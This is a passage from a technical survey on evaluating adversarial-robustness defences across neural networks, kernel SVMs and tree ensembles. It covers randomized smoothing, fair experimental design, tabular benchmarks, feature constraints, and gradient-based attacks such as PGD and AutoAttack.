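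An RBF-kernel SVM can fail in a different way, because noise shrinks its kernel values. Gaussian noise on d features multiplies each value by an average factor of about (1 + 2γσ²)^(−d/2). For γ = 0.05, σ = 0.25 and the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the factor is about 0.09. If the kernel terms add up to 1 on the clean image and the offset b is −0.2, the clean score is 0.8 and the label is positive. On a typical noisy copy, the score is about 0.09 − 0.2 = −0.11. Nearly all the noisy copies then vote for the negative class, and the procedure can certify a large radius around a wrong answer.

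Neural networks have the same weakness. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, Li (2026) smoothed two language models that classify network traffic records written as text. In *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022) made a similar comparison for decision stumps, which are trees with a single split. The table gives certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the vote classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size.

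| Base model and dataset | σ | L2 radius | Trained on clean data | Trained on noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B, CIC-IDS-2018 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 20.6% | 76% |
| Qwen3-8B, CIC-IDS-2018 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 14.4% | 68% |
| LLaMA3-8B, HIKARI-2021 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 33.3% | 82% |
| Qwen3-8B, HIKARI-2021 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 56.7% | 100% |
| Stump ensemble, BreastCancer | 1 | 0.25 | 25.5% | 95.6% |

Guessing would score 25% on CIC-IDS-2018 and 33% on HIKARI-2021, so three of the four language models were no better than chance without noise training. Increasing the amount of noise training also raised certified accuracy on a third dataset, RT-IoT2022, from 4% and 10% with two noisy copies per training record to 76% and 69% with four.

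The rows use different data and noise levels, so they can't be used to rank the families. They show that both a network and a tree-based model can need retraining before smoothing is useful. Retraining produces a new model, so smoothing loses the main attraction of a black-box defence.

Voting doesn't make some models any more robust, even when the certificate is exact. Cohen and colleagues showed that smoothing a two-class linear classifier leaves every prediction unchanged, and that R equals the true distance to the boundary. A single tree split is a linear classifier on one feature. If the split is at 0.5 and the input is 0.499, the exact certificate is 0.001, the same as the robustness radius without voting. Voting can remove thin spikes and small pockets of the wrong class, but it can't move a flat boundary away from the input.

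### Putting a denoiser before a fixed model

Denoised smoothing avoids retraining by cleaning each noisy copy before the model labels it. If D is the denoiser, the base classifier becomes f(D(x + ε)). This is still a function of the noisy copy, so the theorem applies unchanged, and the owner of f needs to supply only labels. Salman and colleagues proposed the method in 2020. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues used a ready-made diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise.

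*Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) describes denoised smoothing as the practical way to avoid training a model from scratch. Its method instead adapts the base model to noise by training only a small number of parameters, and the paper covers both white-box and black-box access to that model.

An evaluator could put one denoiser in front of all three families and give each the same cleaned copies, but the results could still differ. If the denoiser returns a background pixel as 0.03 instead of 0, an SVM's score barely changes, while a tree that splits on that pixel at 0.02 takes the wrong branch. For tabular data, the evaluator would probably have to train a denoiser on that table first.

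### Exact smoothing for decision stumps

For stump ensembles, Horváth and colleagues replaced sampling with an exact calculation of p. An ensemble of stumps averages many functions that each depend on one feature. Their method has three steps:

1. Add together all the stumps that split on the same feature, which gives one step function per feature.
2. Calculate the probability that the noisy feature lands on each step. Since the noise is independent across features, so are the outputs of these functions.
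3. Combine the functions one feature at a time, keeping a table of the probability of every possible total. Rounding the leaf values to a grid, typically of 100 levels, keeps the table small.

The final table gives the exact probability that the average exceeds 0.5, and the usual formula turns it into a radius.

A small example shows why smoothing can make an ensemble more robust but not a single stump. Three stumps each vote 0 or 1 on a different feature, and an input lies 0.32 from every split. With σ = 0.25, each stump is right on 90% of noisy copies, so the majority is right on 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2%, which gives R ≈ 0.48. The plain ensemble changes its label once two features cross their splits, at an L2 distance of 0.32 × √2 ≈ 0.45, so the smoothed ensemble is provably more robust at this input.

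Horváth and colleagues reached 89.6% certified accuracy on MNIST 2s against 6s at an L2 radius of 0.8, compared with 23.0% for the previous best method for tree-based models. The calculation took about 1.2 seconds for roughly 2,000 images. On MNIST 1s against 5s, the exact method gave an average certified radius 33.1% larger than sampling with 100,000 votes per image, because it has no limit like the 0.62 above.

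The exact method does not extend to arbitrary forests, because a deeper tree tests several features together and different trees reuse the same features. It also needs every split position and leaf value, which a black-box defence cannot access. If an evaluator certifies stumps exactly and a network by sampling, part of any difference between their results comes from the certification method. A fair comparison would certify all families with the same sampling procedure and report the exact stump result separately.

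### Experiments on other trees

*Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) compared a plain decision tree with a smoothed one for predicting a property of molecules from 1,024 yes-or-no features. In the tests, changing one feature was always enough to push the plain tree's predicted probability to the wrong extreme. The smoothed tree was consistently more robust.

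They also used the tree's structure to calculate how far an attacker could actually lower the smoothed tree's predicted probability, and compared this with the general bound for any classifier. The two differed by 0.358 on average when the attacker could change one feature. A general certificate can therefore greatly understate the robustness of a particular family of classifier. If a forest has low certified accuracy, the method could prove little about its robustness, but the forest may still be hard to fool.

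Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, applied voting to both a boosted tree ensemble and a neural network. The ensemble, LightGBM, uses 2,381 features of a Windows program, while the network, MalConv, uses the raw bytes. Under the heaviest random corruption, voting and noise training together raised accuracy from 90.28% to 99.32% for LightGBM and from 65.54% to 94.76% for MalConv.

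The network's apparently larger gain may reflect differences in the inputs, noise and corruption that the two models received. The comparison also sets a model trained on clean data and used without voting against one trained on noisy data and used with voting, so it can't separate the effect of voting from that of noisy training. Random corruption is also much easier to withstand than a perturbation that an attacker has searched for.

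The certificate in that paper has a more serious problem. Giri and colleagues use R = σΦ⁻¹(p), but their noise for LightGBM sets some groups of features to zero and adds Gaussian noise to only a tenth of the remaining features. Under the settings they describe, a given feature stays unchanged in 72% of copies, becomes zero in 20% and receives noise in 8%. Suppose a tree splits that feature at 0.5 and the input has the value 0.499. About 96% of copies fall below the split, so with σ = 0.3 and enough votes the formula gives a radius of about 0.5. If an attacker raises the value by just 0.002, to 0.501, about 76% of copies fall above the split and the majority label flips. An evaluator should therefore check that the noise in the code matches the noise in the theorem.

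Tree ensembles can also be certified without voting over noisy copies. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) checked whether any point in a box around a malicious network flow could evade plain tree ensembles. At ε = 0.5, it certified detection of at least 98.8% of flows for a random forest and 99.3% for XGBoost. Smoothing can add little when a plain forest is already this robust.

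A literature search found no smoothing experiment on a kernel SVM and none that compares all three families.

### What to report

An evaluator who runs that comparison should use the same σ, number of votes and error rate for every family, and report:

- Certified accuracy at several radii, including zero. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3, using the best noise level for each. An average radius is less informative, since a model that gives every input the same label can have a very large one.
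- The abstention rate. Abstentions count as errors in certified accuracy, but a model that abstains has a different problem from one that is confidently wrong.
- Clean accuracy with and without the vote. The two ImageNet models just mentioned had clean accuracies of 67% and 44%, so the larger radius was expensive.
- Queries per prediction and per certificate. Li used 200 votes, which limits R to about 0.456 at σ = 0.25. The median radius for three of the six model and dataset pairs was exactly this limit, so more votes might have separated them.

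If retraining was necessary, the report should also include the retrained model without the vote.

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy (up to the small error rate), whereas accuracy under an attack is an upper bound. If a smoothed model's certified accuracy at some radius is higher than the plain model's accuracy under attack at the same L2 budget, the defence has a positive gain, even if the attack was weak. Cohen and colleagues made this comparison for networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. If the certified accuracy is lower, the comparison doesn't show whether the gain is positive.

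### Norms, categories and cost

The certificate is in the L2 norm, but an L∞ attacker can change all d features by up to ε each, so R must be at least ε√d to cover the attack. The maximum radius of 0.62 from 1,000 votes therefore covers an L∞ budget of only 0.022 on a 784-pixel image, far below the 0.3 common on MNIST. On a table with 14 features, it covers 0.166.

Replacing Gaussian noise with uniform noise does not help. For uniform noise between −r and r on each feature, Lee and colleagues derived an L∞ radius of 2r(1 − (1.5 − p)^(1/d)). With r = 0.3 and 784 pixels, this is about 0.0005 even if p = 1, which is less than one step on a pixel's brightness scale. *Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness* (2020) concluded that Gaussian noise is also appropriate for L∞ certificates.

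Categorical features need separate treatment because there is no meaningful distance between two protocols or two job titles. Lee and colleagues used noise that keeps each value with a fixed probability and otherwise replaces it with a random one, which certifies against changes to a limited number of features. Horváth and colleagues combined an L2 radius on the numerical features with a limit on the number of changed categories. On the Adult census dataset, balanced accuracy was 77.5% on clean data and 61.7% when predictions also had to be certified against an L2 change of 0.25 and one changed category.

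Tables also contain features that an attacker can't control, such as the size of a server's reply. Li added noise only to the controllable ones, and abstentions for LLaMA3-8B on CIC-IDS-2018 fell from 68% to 8%. Part of the drop came from training the model on the same kind of noise. Certified accuracy was 4 to 19 percentage points higher than for models trained for noise on all features.

How long smoothing takes depends on whether the user wants a prediction or a certificate. Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds to classify an ImageNet image with 100 votes, but the procedure abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 votes, it abstained on 1%. A certificate with 100,000 votes took 110 seconds. Certifying 1,000 test inputs with that many votes each takes 100 million queries, which may be practical for a small forest on a local machine but not for a model behind a paid interface.

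## Choosing models and data so that families can be compared

Researchers often test a defence on neural networks with images, and on SVMs or tree ensembles with small tabular datasets. Chang and colleagues evaluated BAARD this way. If the defence helps the networks more, the cause could be either the classifier family or the data, because both differ between the experiments.

A little algebra shows why. Suppose the gain (robust accuracy with the defence minus robust accuracy without it) is an overall level plus a family effect F and a data effect D. Then

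gain(network, images) − gain(SVM, table) = (F_network − F_SVM) + (D_images − D_table).

The experiment measures only the sum of the two effects, so a difference of 30 points could be 30 + 0, 0 + 30 or 50 − 20. Using more test inputs makes the estimate of the sum more precise but doesn't help to separate the effects.

### The crossed design

Training every family on every dataset solves this problem, because D cancels when a network and an SVM are compared on the same data. It also shows whether the difference between families changes with the data, a possibility the formula does not account for.

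Yang and colleagues came close to this design. They tested nearest-neighbour classifiers, a decision tree and a random forest on nine datasets, with and without a defence. The defence removes training points that lie too close to points of another class, then retrains the model. They divided the average size of the adversarial perturbations found with the defence by the average size without it, so a ratio above 1 means the defence helped.

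| Dataset | Decision tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 2.37 | 1.04 |
| Fourclass | 3.04 | 3.59 |

Someone who tested the tree only on the credit data and the forest only on Fourclass would conclude that the forest benefits more (3.59 against 2.37). With the datasets swapped, the tree would seem to benefit far more (3.04 against 1.04).

Images need preprocessing before all the families can handle them easily. Yang and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA) to replace the 784 pixels of each image with 25 weighted sums that keep as much of the variation as possible. It is best to fit the PCA on training images only and treat it as the first layer of every model, so that each model takes pixels as input and outputs a label. Pixel-based defences such as median smoothing then still work, and the attack budget still applies to pixels.

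PCA also keeps L2 distances easy to interpret. It computes z = W(x − μ), where the rows of W are perpendicular and have length 1. A change δ in z corresponds to a pixel change Wᵀδ of the same L2 norm, and no smaller pixel change produces it. The L2 robustness radius is therefore the same in both spaces, as long as the pixels stay within their allowed range. This does not hold for L∞, or when the evaluator measures distances after the model's later layers have rescaled z. Evaluators can also test a convolutional network on the raw pixels to check whether PCA changed the defence's gain.

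Every family should also train on the same rows. An SVM may need a subsample of a large dataset, because a full kernel matrix takes 800 megabytes for 10,000 rows but about 12 terabytes for 1.2 million. If the network then trains on all the rows, a difference between the two could come from the amount of training data rather than the family.

### What current benchmarks offer

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *TabularBench*, assembled five real two-class datasets with known rules linking their features. The datasets cover phishing addresses (URL), loans (LCLD), survival in intensive care (WIDS), botnet traffic and malware. They evaluated more than 200 neural networks and found that clean accuracy was a poor guide to robustness. On URL, five architectures with standard training had clean accuracies between 92.5% and 94.4%, but robust accuracies between 8.9% and 58.0%.

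Later benchmarks widened the choice of data and models. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) added many purely numerical tables. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) added tree ensembles and two foundation models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL. Both foundation models are transformers pretrained on synthetic tables, and they classify a new row by processing it alongside labelled examples, without further training. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of enforcing the rules of financial data.

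| Benchmark | Data | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Simonetto and colleagues | 5 tables with rules linking features | 5 neural architectures |
| He and colleagues | 11 tables, 3 of them with categories | Logistic regression, 3 networks |
| Djilani and colleagues | URL, LCLD and WIDS | 5 networks, random forest, XGBoost, 2 foundation models |
| Zeng and colleagues | 4 financial tables | A network, XGBoost, an ensemble of different model types |

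None of the four includes a kernel SVM. Yadav and colleagues tested kernel machines and networks on image and tabular data, but did not test trees. An evaluator who wants to compare all three families has to combine these resources.

Some of the datasets are unsuitable for measuring a defence. On the malware data in TabularBench, all five undefended architectures kept at least 92% accuracy under attack, which leaves a defence almost nothing to improve. Other datasets have too few cases of the class that matters. Zeng and colleagues used a tenth of a card-fraud dataset and tested on a fifth of that. With a fraud rate of 0.17%, this leaves about ten fraud cases in the test set. As might be expected with so few cases, the network's score under attack varied widely across three seeds (0.598, with a standard deviation of 0.262).

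### A plan and its cost

A reasonable plan has seven models:

- **Neural networks:** a fully connected network and STG, a network from TabularBench that learns which features to ignore.
- **Kernel SVMs:** one with the RBF kernel and one with the Laplacian kernel, exp(−‖x − z‖/σ), which falls off more sharply close to each stored point.
- **Tree ensembles:** a random forest and XGBoost.
- **Nearest neighbour:** a cheap extra family that returns the label of the closest training point. Yang and colleagues give an efficient exact attack for it.

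Six datasets would cover the main kinds of input: MNIST and Fashion-MNIST after PCA, two numerical tables such as house_16H and MiniBooNE from TabAttackBench, and URL and LCLD for categories and linked features. Training seven models on each dataset with five seeds gives 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 trained models. Testing each with and without the defence, at three budgets and under two attacks, takes 2,520 evaluations. With 500 test inputs each, that is 1.26 million attacked inputs, or about 15 days on one processor at one second per input. Tuning each model over 40 settings, once per dataset, adds 1,680 training runs.

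A defence that does not use the model, such as an autoencoder trained on clean data, needs training only once per dataset and seed, and all seven models should share that trained copy. If the full plan requires too much computation, using three seeds and one budget reduces it to 504 evaluations. Dropping a family from some of the datasets saves less and brings back the original problem. Rajhans and Khawarev, for instance, left the neural network out of two of their four datasets because of the computation required.

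Each seed should change the split between training and test data. An SVM or a nearest-neighbour classifier trained twice on the same rows gives the same model, so changing only the training seed would make these families look perfectly stable. Djilani and colleagues repeated each attack five times on the same trained models. Their standard deviations, at most 1.6 points for the strongest attack, measure the randomness of the attack, not the variation between training runs.

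Adding datasets is usually more useful than adding seeds, because a claim about families has to hold on new data. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared TabPFN with XGBoost on 49 datasets with ten seeds each. For each dataset, it averaged each model's results over the seeds, then took the difference between the models. The same procedure suits bounded attacks, although the paper's own tests corrupted the training data or transformed the features.

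### Why each family needs at least two models

Djilani and colleagues ran nine models on the same three datasets. The table shows the percentage of positive-class inputs that each model still labelled correctly under their strongest attack. This attack combines a gradient method with a genetic search, but only the genetic search can work on the trees.

| Model | LCLD | URL | WIDS |
|---|---|---|---|
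| RLN (network) | 0.0 | 10.6 | 60.9 |
| STG (network) | 52.6 | 56.9 | 63.6 |
| TabNet (network) | 0.3 | 9.1 | 5.5 |
| TabTransformer (network) | 5.6 | 8.3 | 46.0 |
| VIME (network) | 2.8 | 47.1 | 50.3 |
| Random forest | 27.5 | 48.3 | 11.0 |
| XGBoost | 10.3 | 16.3 | 35.7 |
| TabPFNv2 (foundation model) | 9.0 | 25.2 | 30.8 |
| TabICL (foundation model) | 10.2 | 20.2 | 30.5 |

On URL, which family comes out ahead depends on the models chosen. Networks lead by 40.6 points when STG is compared with XGBoost, but trees lead by 40.0 when TabTransformer is compared with the random forest. The family averages are only about six points apart, at 26.4 for the networks and 32.3 for the trees.

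With only one model per family, a difference between families can't be told apart from a difference between the particular models chosen. A second model shows how much results vary within a family, and a gap between families means little unless it is large compared with that variation. Two models per family is the bare minimum, because two can easily miss the extremes.

Which kernel machine beats a network can also depend on the dataset. Yadav and colleagues compared a network with kernel ridge regression and a recursive feature machine, a kernel method that also learns how to weight the features. At their smallest budget, accuracy on phishing data was 63.5% for the feature machine, 42.0% for the network and 31.1% for ridge regression. On bank marketing data, it was 85.7% for ridge regression, 84.3% for the network and 75.0% for the feature machine. Only one of the two kernel machines beat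 the network on each dataset at this budget, although the paper concludes that kernel machines are more robust on both.

### Tuning without favouring a family

Settings that barely affect clean accuracy can change robustness a lot.

For an SVM, the relevant hyperparameters are the kernel width and the penalty C. Many papers give the width as a length scale σ, where γ = 1/(2σ²) for the RBF kernel, so a small σ means a large γ. C sets how heavily training errors are penalised. With a large C, the boundary bends around individual training points and can pass close to ordinary inputs. Yadav and colleagues found that smaller length scales generally made Laplacian-kernel models more robust but sometimes reduced clean accuracy, while the RBF results depended more on the dataset. They used a gradient attack, and narrow kernels can flatten the gradient, so some of the apparent improvement could be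 gradient masking.

The main settings for tree models are depth and the number of trees. Deeper trees cut the space into smaller boxes, which can put a boundary closer to the input. Averaging many trees can remove some of the small pockets. On eight of the nine datasets of Yang and colleagues, the attacks needed larger perturbations for the forest than for the single tree, though the attack on the tree was exact and those on the forest were not. Depth and the number of trees should follow the same rule on every dataset. Rajhans and Khawarev used 200 trees on two datasets and 100 shallower ones on the other two, so a difference between the two pairs of datasets may partly come from the models.

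Architecture, training time and regularisation all matter for neural networks. In experiments by Yadav and colleagues, a large residual network had higher clean accuracy than the small LeNet but lost accuracy faster as the budget grew.

A fair procedure gives every model the same number of settings to try, the same validation data and the same selection criterion, and finishes before anyone runs an attack. Yadav and colleagues chose settings by clean validation accuracy, but tried 56 combinations for the SVM and 20 for kernel logistic regression. In *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) also used validation accuracy to choose the number and depth of trees for their random forests. Tuning one family for robustness would raise its undefended score and leave less room for the defence to improve it.

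Several settings can still have almost the same clean accuracy, so it is worth repeating the evaluation on at least one dataset with every setting within about one percentage point of the best. If the gain from the defence varies more between those settings than between families, tuning explains more of the variation than the choice of family does.

### Unequal clean accuracy

Even well-tuned models will differ in clean accuracy. On WIDS, the random forest recognised 49.3% of positive cases before any attack and XGBoost recognised 80.4%. Under attack, these rates fell to 11.0% and 35.7%, or 22% and 44% of the clean scores. The forest is less robust by either measure, but much of the 25-point gap under attack was there before the attack.

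One solution is to attack only inputs that the model labels correctly. Yang and colleagues drew 100 such inputs for each classifier, so the inputs could differ between classifiers. A stricter version uses only inputs that every model labels correctly, but these tend to be easy, and there may be few of them. If seven models are each 90% accurate and make independent errors, all seven are right on only 48% of inputs. The best choice is to report the gain on all test inputs and repeat the comparison on the inputs that every model labels correctly.

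Accuracy can mislead when one class is rare. In TabularBench's botnet data, a model that labels everything legitimate is 99.3% accurate. Simonetto and colleagues therefore measured robust accuracy only on the class that an attacker wants to disguise. But a model that labels everything as that class would score 100%, so evaluations should also report precision or another measure that accounts for false alarms.

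### What ε means after scaling

Two papers can both use ε = 0.3 in the L∞ norm but allow very different attacks. Yang and colleagues scaled each feature to run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 0.3 would mean 30% of its range. Rajhans and Khawarev divided each feature by its standard deviation, so their 0.3 means 0.3 standard deviations. The table applies both scalings to three invented features.

| Feature | Range | Standard deviation | 0.3 on a 0–1 scale | 0.3 standard deviations |
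|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age in years | 17 to 90 | 14 | 21.9 | 4.2 |
| Bank balance | 0 to 100,000 | 5,000 | 30,000 | 1,500 |
| Flag that is 1 for 1% of people | 0 to 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 |

A standard deviation cannot exceed half the range, so the first budget is always at least twice the second. For skewed features, the ratio can be much larger. The 0–1 scale also depends on extreme values, so one customer with a balance of 200,000 would double the budget for everybody.

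Scaling also affects the models. An RBF kernel adds up squared differences across features, so rescaling a feature changes how much it counts. A tree trained on the rescaled feature splits at the matching value and makes the same predictions. The cleanest arrangement is to set a budget for each feature in its original units and put any scaling inside the model, so that every family faces the same attacker.

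### Inputs that could really exist

A yes/no feature can only be 0 or 1, but a standard attack may change a 0 to 0.3. This can bias a comparison between families, because a tree that splits the feature at 0.5 treats 0.3 as 0, while a network or an SVM responds to a value that no real record could have. Yang and colleagues point out that any two different binary records are exactly 1 apart in L∞. If the attacker must use valid values, a budget below 1 therefore allows no changes, and a budget of 1 allows any change. It makes more sense to limit how many of these features the attacker can change.

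Categories such as card type raise a similar problem. Software usually turns a card type into several columns, with a 1 for the actual type and 0 for the rest. Zeng and colleagues repair an attacked record by setting the largest of these values to 1 and the others to 0. With their budget of 0.1, the original type keeps at least 0.9 and no other can exceed 0.1. The repaired record is therefore valid, but the attacker can never change its card type. If categories are stored as plain numbers instead, an attack can produce values that match no category. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) found values up to 247,739 in a category column called State.

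Features can also depend on each other. In URL, the host name cannot be longer than the whole address. In LCLD, the monthly instalment follows from the loan amount A, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months t:

instalment = A·r(1 + r)^t / ((1 + r)^t − 1).

A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of about 332. If the attacker lowers the amount to 9,000, the instalment has to fall to about 299.

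If evaluators only discard invalid records after an ordinary attack, a vulnerable model can seem almost invulnerable. On LCLD, Zeng and colleagues found that an average of 3.7 attacks on a neural network succeeded after this filtering. When they instead recalculated the instalment after every step and let the attack change only features that a borrower controls, 2,832.3 succeeded at the same budget.

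Filtering can also reverse a ranking of families. On a dataset of online payments, a query attack reduced the network's score to 0.109 and XGBoost's to 0.037, so the network looked more robust. After filtering, XGBoost scored 0.548 and the network 0.432. But the network's clean score was 0.433, so the filter had removed nearly all of the attack's effect on the network.

Limits on what an attacker can control matter separately from validity. On the same payments data, a gradient attack that kept card types and other categories valid succeeded 93.7 times on average against the network. When it was also restricted to features a fraudster can control, it succeeded 4.3 times. A feature can also be easier to change in one direction than the other. Chen and colleagues note that removing a signature from malware is easier than adding one from Microsoft. They give each feature j its own limits, −l_j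 ≤ δ_j ≤ u_j, with more room where changes are easier. All families should be tested under the same limits.

These rules matter especially when the defence is a detector. If the attacks produce impossible records, a detector can score well by catching inputs that a simple validity check would reject. The undefended system should include that check, so that the evaluation measures only what the detector adds.

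## Attacking neural networks and kernel support vector machines

A weak attack can distort the measured gain from a defence. Han and Rubinstein attacked an RBF-kernel SVM that recognises all ten MNIST digits. Plain gradient descent fooled it on about 24% of images, while a better attack fooled it on every image. If a defence for this SVM kept 80% of images correct under attack, an evaluator who relied on the first attack would think the undefended SVM kept 76%, and would report a gain of 4 points instead of 80.

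An evaluation should use the strongest attack available for each family of classifier and also run one common attack on all of them. The strongest attack brings measured robust accuracy as close as possible to its true value, while the common attack allows the families to be compared using the same method. An input counts towards robust accuracy only if the model labels it correctly under both attacks.

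### Projected gradient descent

The basic attack on neural networks is projected gradient descent (PGD). It searches within the budget for the input with the largest classification loss, usually the cross-entropy −log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the true class. It works as follows:

1. Start at the original input, or at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
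3. Take a step of size η. For an L∞ budget, every feature moves by η in the direction of its gradient's sign. For an L2 budget, the input moves a distance η along the gradient.
4. If the new point lies outside the budget or the valid range of a feature, replace it with the nearest allowed point. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of iterations.

For L∞, one iteration is

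x_new = P(x + η · sign(∇L(x))),

where P is the projection. Take an input (0.50, 0.30) with ε = 0.1 and η = 0.04, and suppose the loss rises with the first feature and falls with the second. The first two steps lead to (0.54, 0.26) and (0.58, 0.22). The third would lead to (0.62, 0.18), which is too far from the start, so the projection returns (0.60, 0.20).

### What AutoAttack adds

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. With a fixed step, the loss tends to level off after a few iterations, and running the attack for longer achieves little. The trouble with cross-entropy is that its gradient shrinks as the network becomes more confident. With two classes and logits z, the gradient is

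−(1 − p_y) ∇(z_y − z_other).

When p_y is extremely close to 1, rounding can turn the loss gradient into zero. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant makes the network more confident without changing any predicted label, so it can stop PGD from finding adversarial examples that still exist.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy** starts with a step of 2ε. It halves the step when fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or when the best loss has stopped improving, and then continues from the best point so far.
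- **Auto-PGD with another loss** aims at nine wrong classes in turn. The loss divides the gap between logits by a second gap, so the scale of the logits cancels.
- **FAB** uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- **Square Attack** is a random search that uses the model's scores and no gradients, with 5,000 queries per input.

A classifier counts as fooled on an input if any of the four attacks succeeds. The table shows why this matters, giving the robust accuracy of three networks in the study under each attack and under all four together. The L∞ budget was 0.031 for the two CIFAR-10 networks and 0.3 for the MNIST network.

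| Network | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, scale-free loss | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, network A | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| CIFAR-10, network B | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| MNIST, network C | 98.53% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |

Network A has the large logits described above, and PGD became much more effective once Croce and Hein divided the logits by a constant. FAB worked well on network A but found nothing on network B, where the random search beat every gradient attack. Across 49 deterministic models from published papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but one case, and in 13 cases the difference exceeded 10 points.

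AutoAttack remains the accepted standard for image networks. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for robust models. But the standard version does not fit the two-class tables common in tests of SVMs and trees. Its scale-free loss is

−(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3)),

where z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest logits, and a two-class model has no third logit. The version that aims at a chosen class needs a fourth. For two classes, an evaluator can run Auto-PGD on the plain gap z_y − z_other, together with FAB and Square Attack. The gap and the cross-entropy give the same sign steps until the factor 1 − p_y rounds to zero, so nothing is lost by dropping the cross-entropy.

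Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object to measuring robustness at a single ε, because the more robust of two models at one ε can be the less robust at another. When they varied ε on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places in the L2 ranking. They use attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation of each input, then plot a robustness curve showing, for every ε, the share of inputs that need a perturbation larger than ε. With a budget of 4,000 queries, their combination of L2 attacks matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defences not used to build it. Such robustness curves suit comparisons between families of classifier, since attacks on SVMs and trees can also return a distance for each input.

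### The gradient of an RBF-kernel SVM

In the SVM's score, f(x) = Σ α_i y_i exp(−γ‖x − x_i‖²) + b, the input x appears only in the squared distances, and the gradient of ‖x − x_i‖² is 2(x − x_i). By the chain rule,

∇f(x) = −2γ Σ α_i y_i (x − x_i) exp(−γ‖x − x_i‖²).

To change a positive label to a negative one, the attacker moves the input along −∇f, where f is the SVM's decision function. This direction is a sum of terms pointing away from the positive support vectors and towards the negative ones, and the nearest support vectors contribute most when γ is large. To change a negative label to a positive one, the attacker moves along +∇f. Steps and projections work as in PGD.

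Suppose a kernel SVM has a positive stored point at (0, 0) and a negative one at (1, 0), with weights of 1, b = 0 and γ = 1. At x = (0.2, 0.1) the score is 0.43 and the gradient is about (−1.22, −0.09), so the score falls fastest almost directly to the right, towards the negative point. Four L∞ steps of 0.1 bring the first feature to 0.6, past the boundary at 0.5.

With more than two classes, scikit-learn trains one SVM for every pair of classes and predicts the class that gets the most votes, so ten digits require 45 SVMs. The vote count changes only in jumps, so its gradient is useless to an attacker. The attacker can instead use the gradient of the margin for the SVM that separates the true class from a chosen wrong one, and check the overall label after each step.

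Biggio and colleagues (2013) were the first to attack kernel SVMs with gradients. According to *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), earlier attacks covered only linear classifiers and those for which one class occupies a convex region. Biggio and colleagues tested their attack on malicious-PDF detectors that use keyword counts as features. The attacker could add keywords but not remove any. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade a linear SVM. The RBF-kernel SVM took somewhat more additions to evade, and the neural network seemed much more robust than either SVM.

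Most of the network's advantage came from the attack. The attack followed the network's final output, which was nearly flat far from the boundary, so for many files it never got started. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that rewards similarity to known legitimate files:

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − x_i)/h).

The attacker minimises F, where g is the classifier's score, the sum runs over n legitimate files x_i, k is a kernel that decreases with distance, h sets its width, and λ sets the weight of the new term. The new term provides a slope where g is flat, and it made the attack far more successful against the network. It also helped against an RBF-kernel SVM with γ = 1, but made the attack on the linear SVM less efficient. A comparison using only the first attack would have made the network seem more robust than it was.

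### When the SVM's gradient vanishes

Kernel values can become too small for the computer to represent accurately. With γ = 10 and an input at distance 3 from the nearest support vectors (the stored points with nonzero weights), each kernel value is at most e⁻⁹⁰ ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁴⁰. This is below the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic stores at full precision, about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸. Numbers below that limit lose digits, and some systems replace them with zero. At a distance of 3.3, the kernel value is about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁸, which is zero in any 32-bit calculation. The gradient is then also zero, so the attack doesn't move from its starting point.

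Such distances are ordinary. In a table with five independent features, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1, two random rows are typically about √10 ≈ 3.2 apart.

Biggio and colleagues rescale the gradient to length 1 before each step. This helps when the gradient is small but accurate, but not when it is zero. The rescaling can also fail when the gradient is nonzero. For example, one support vector with weight 1 at distance 3 gives a gradient of length 5 × 10⁻³⁸. To compute that length, the software squares the entries, and the squares round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

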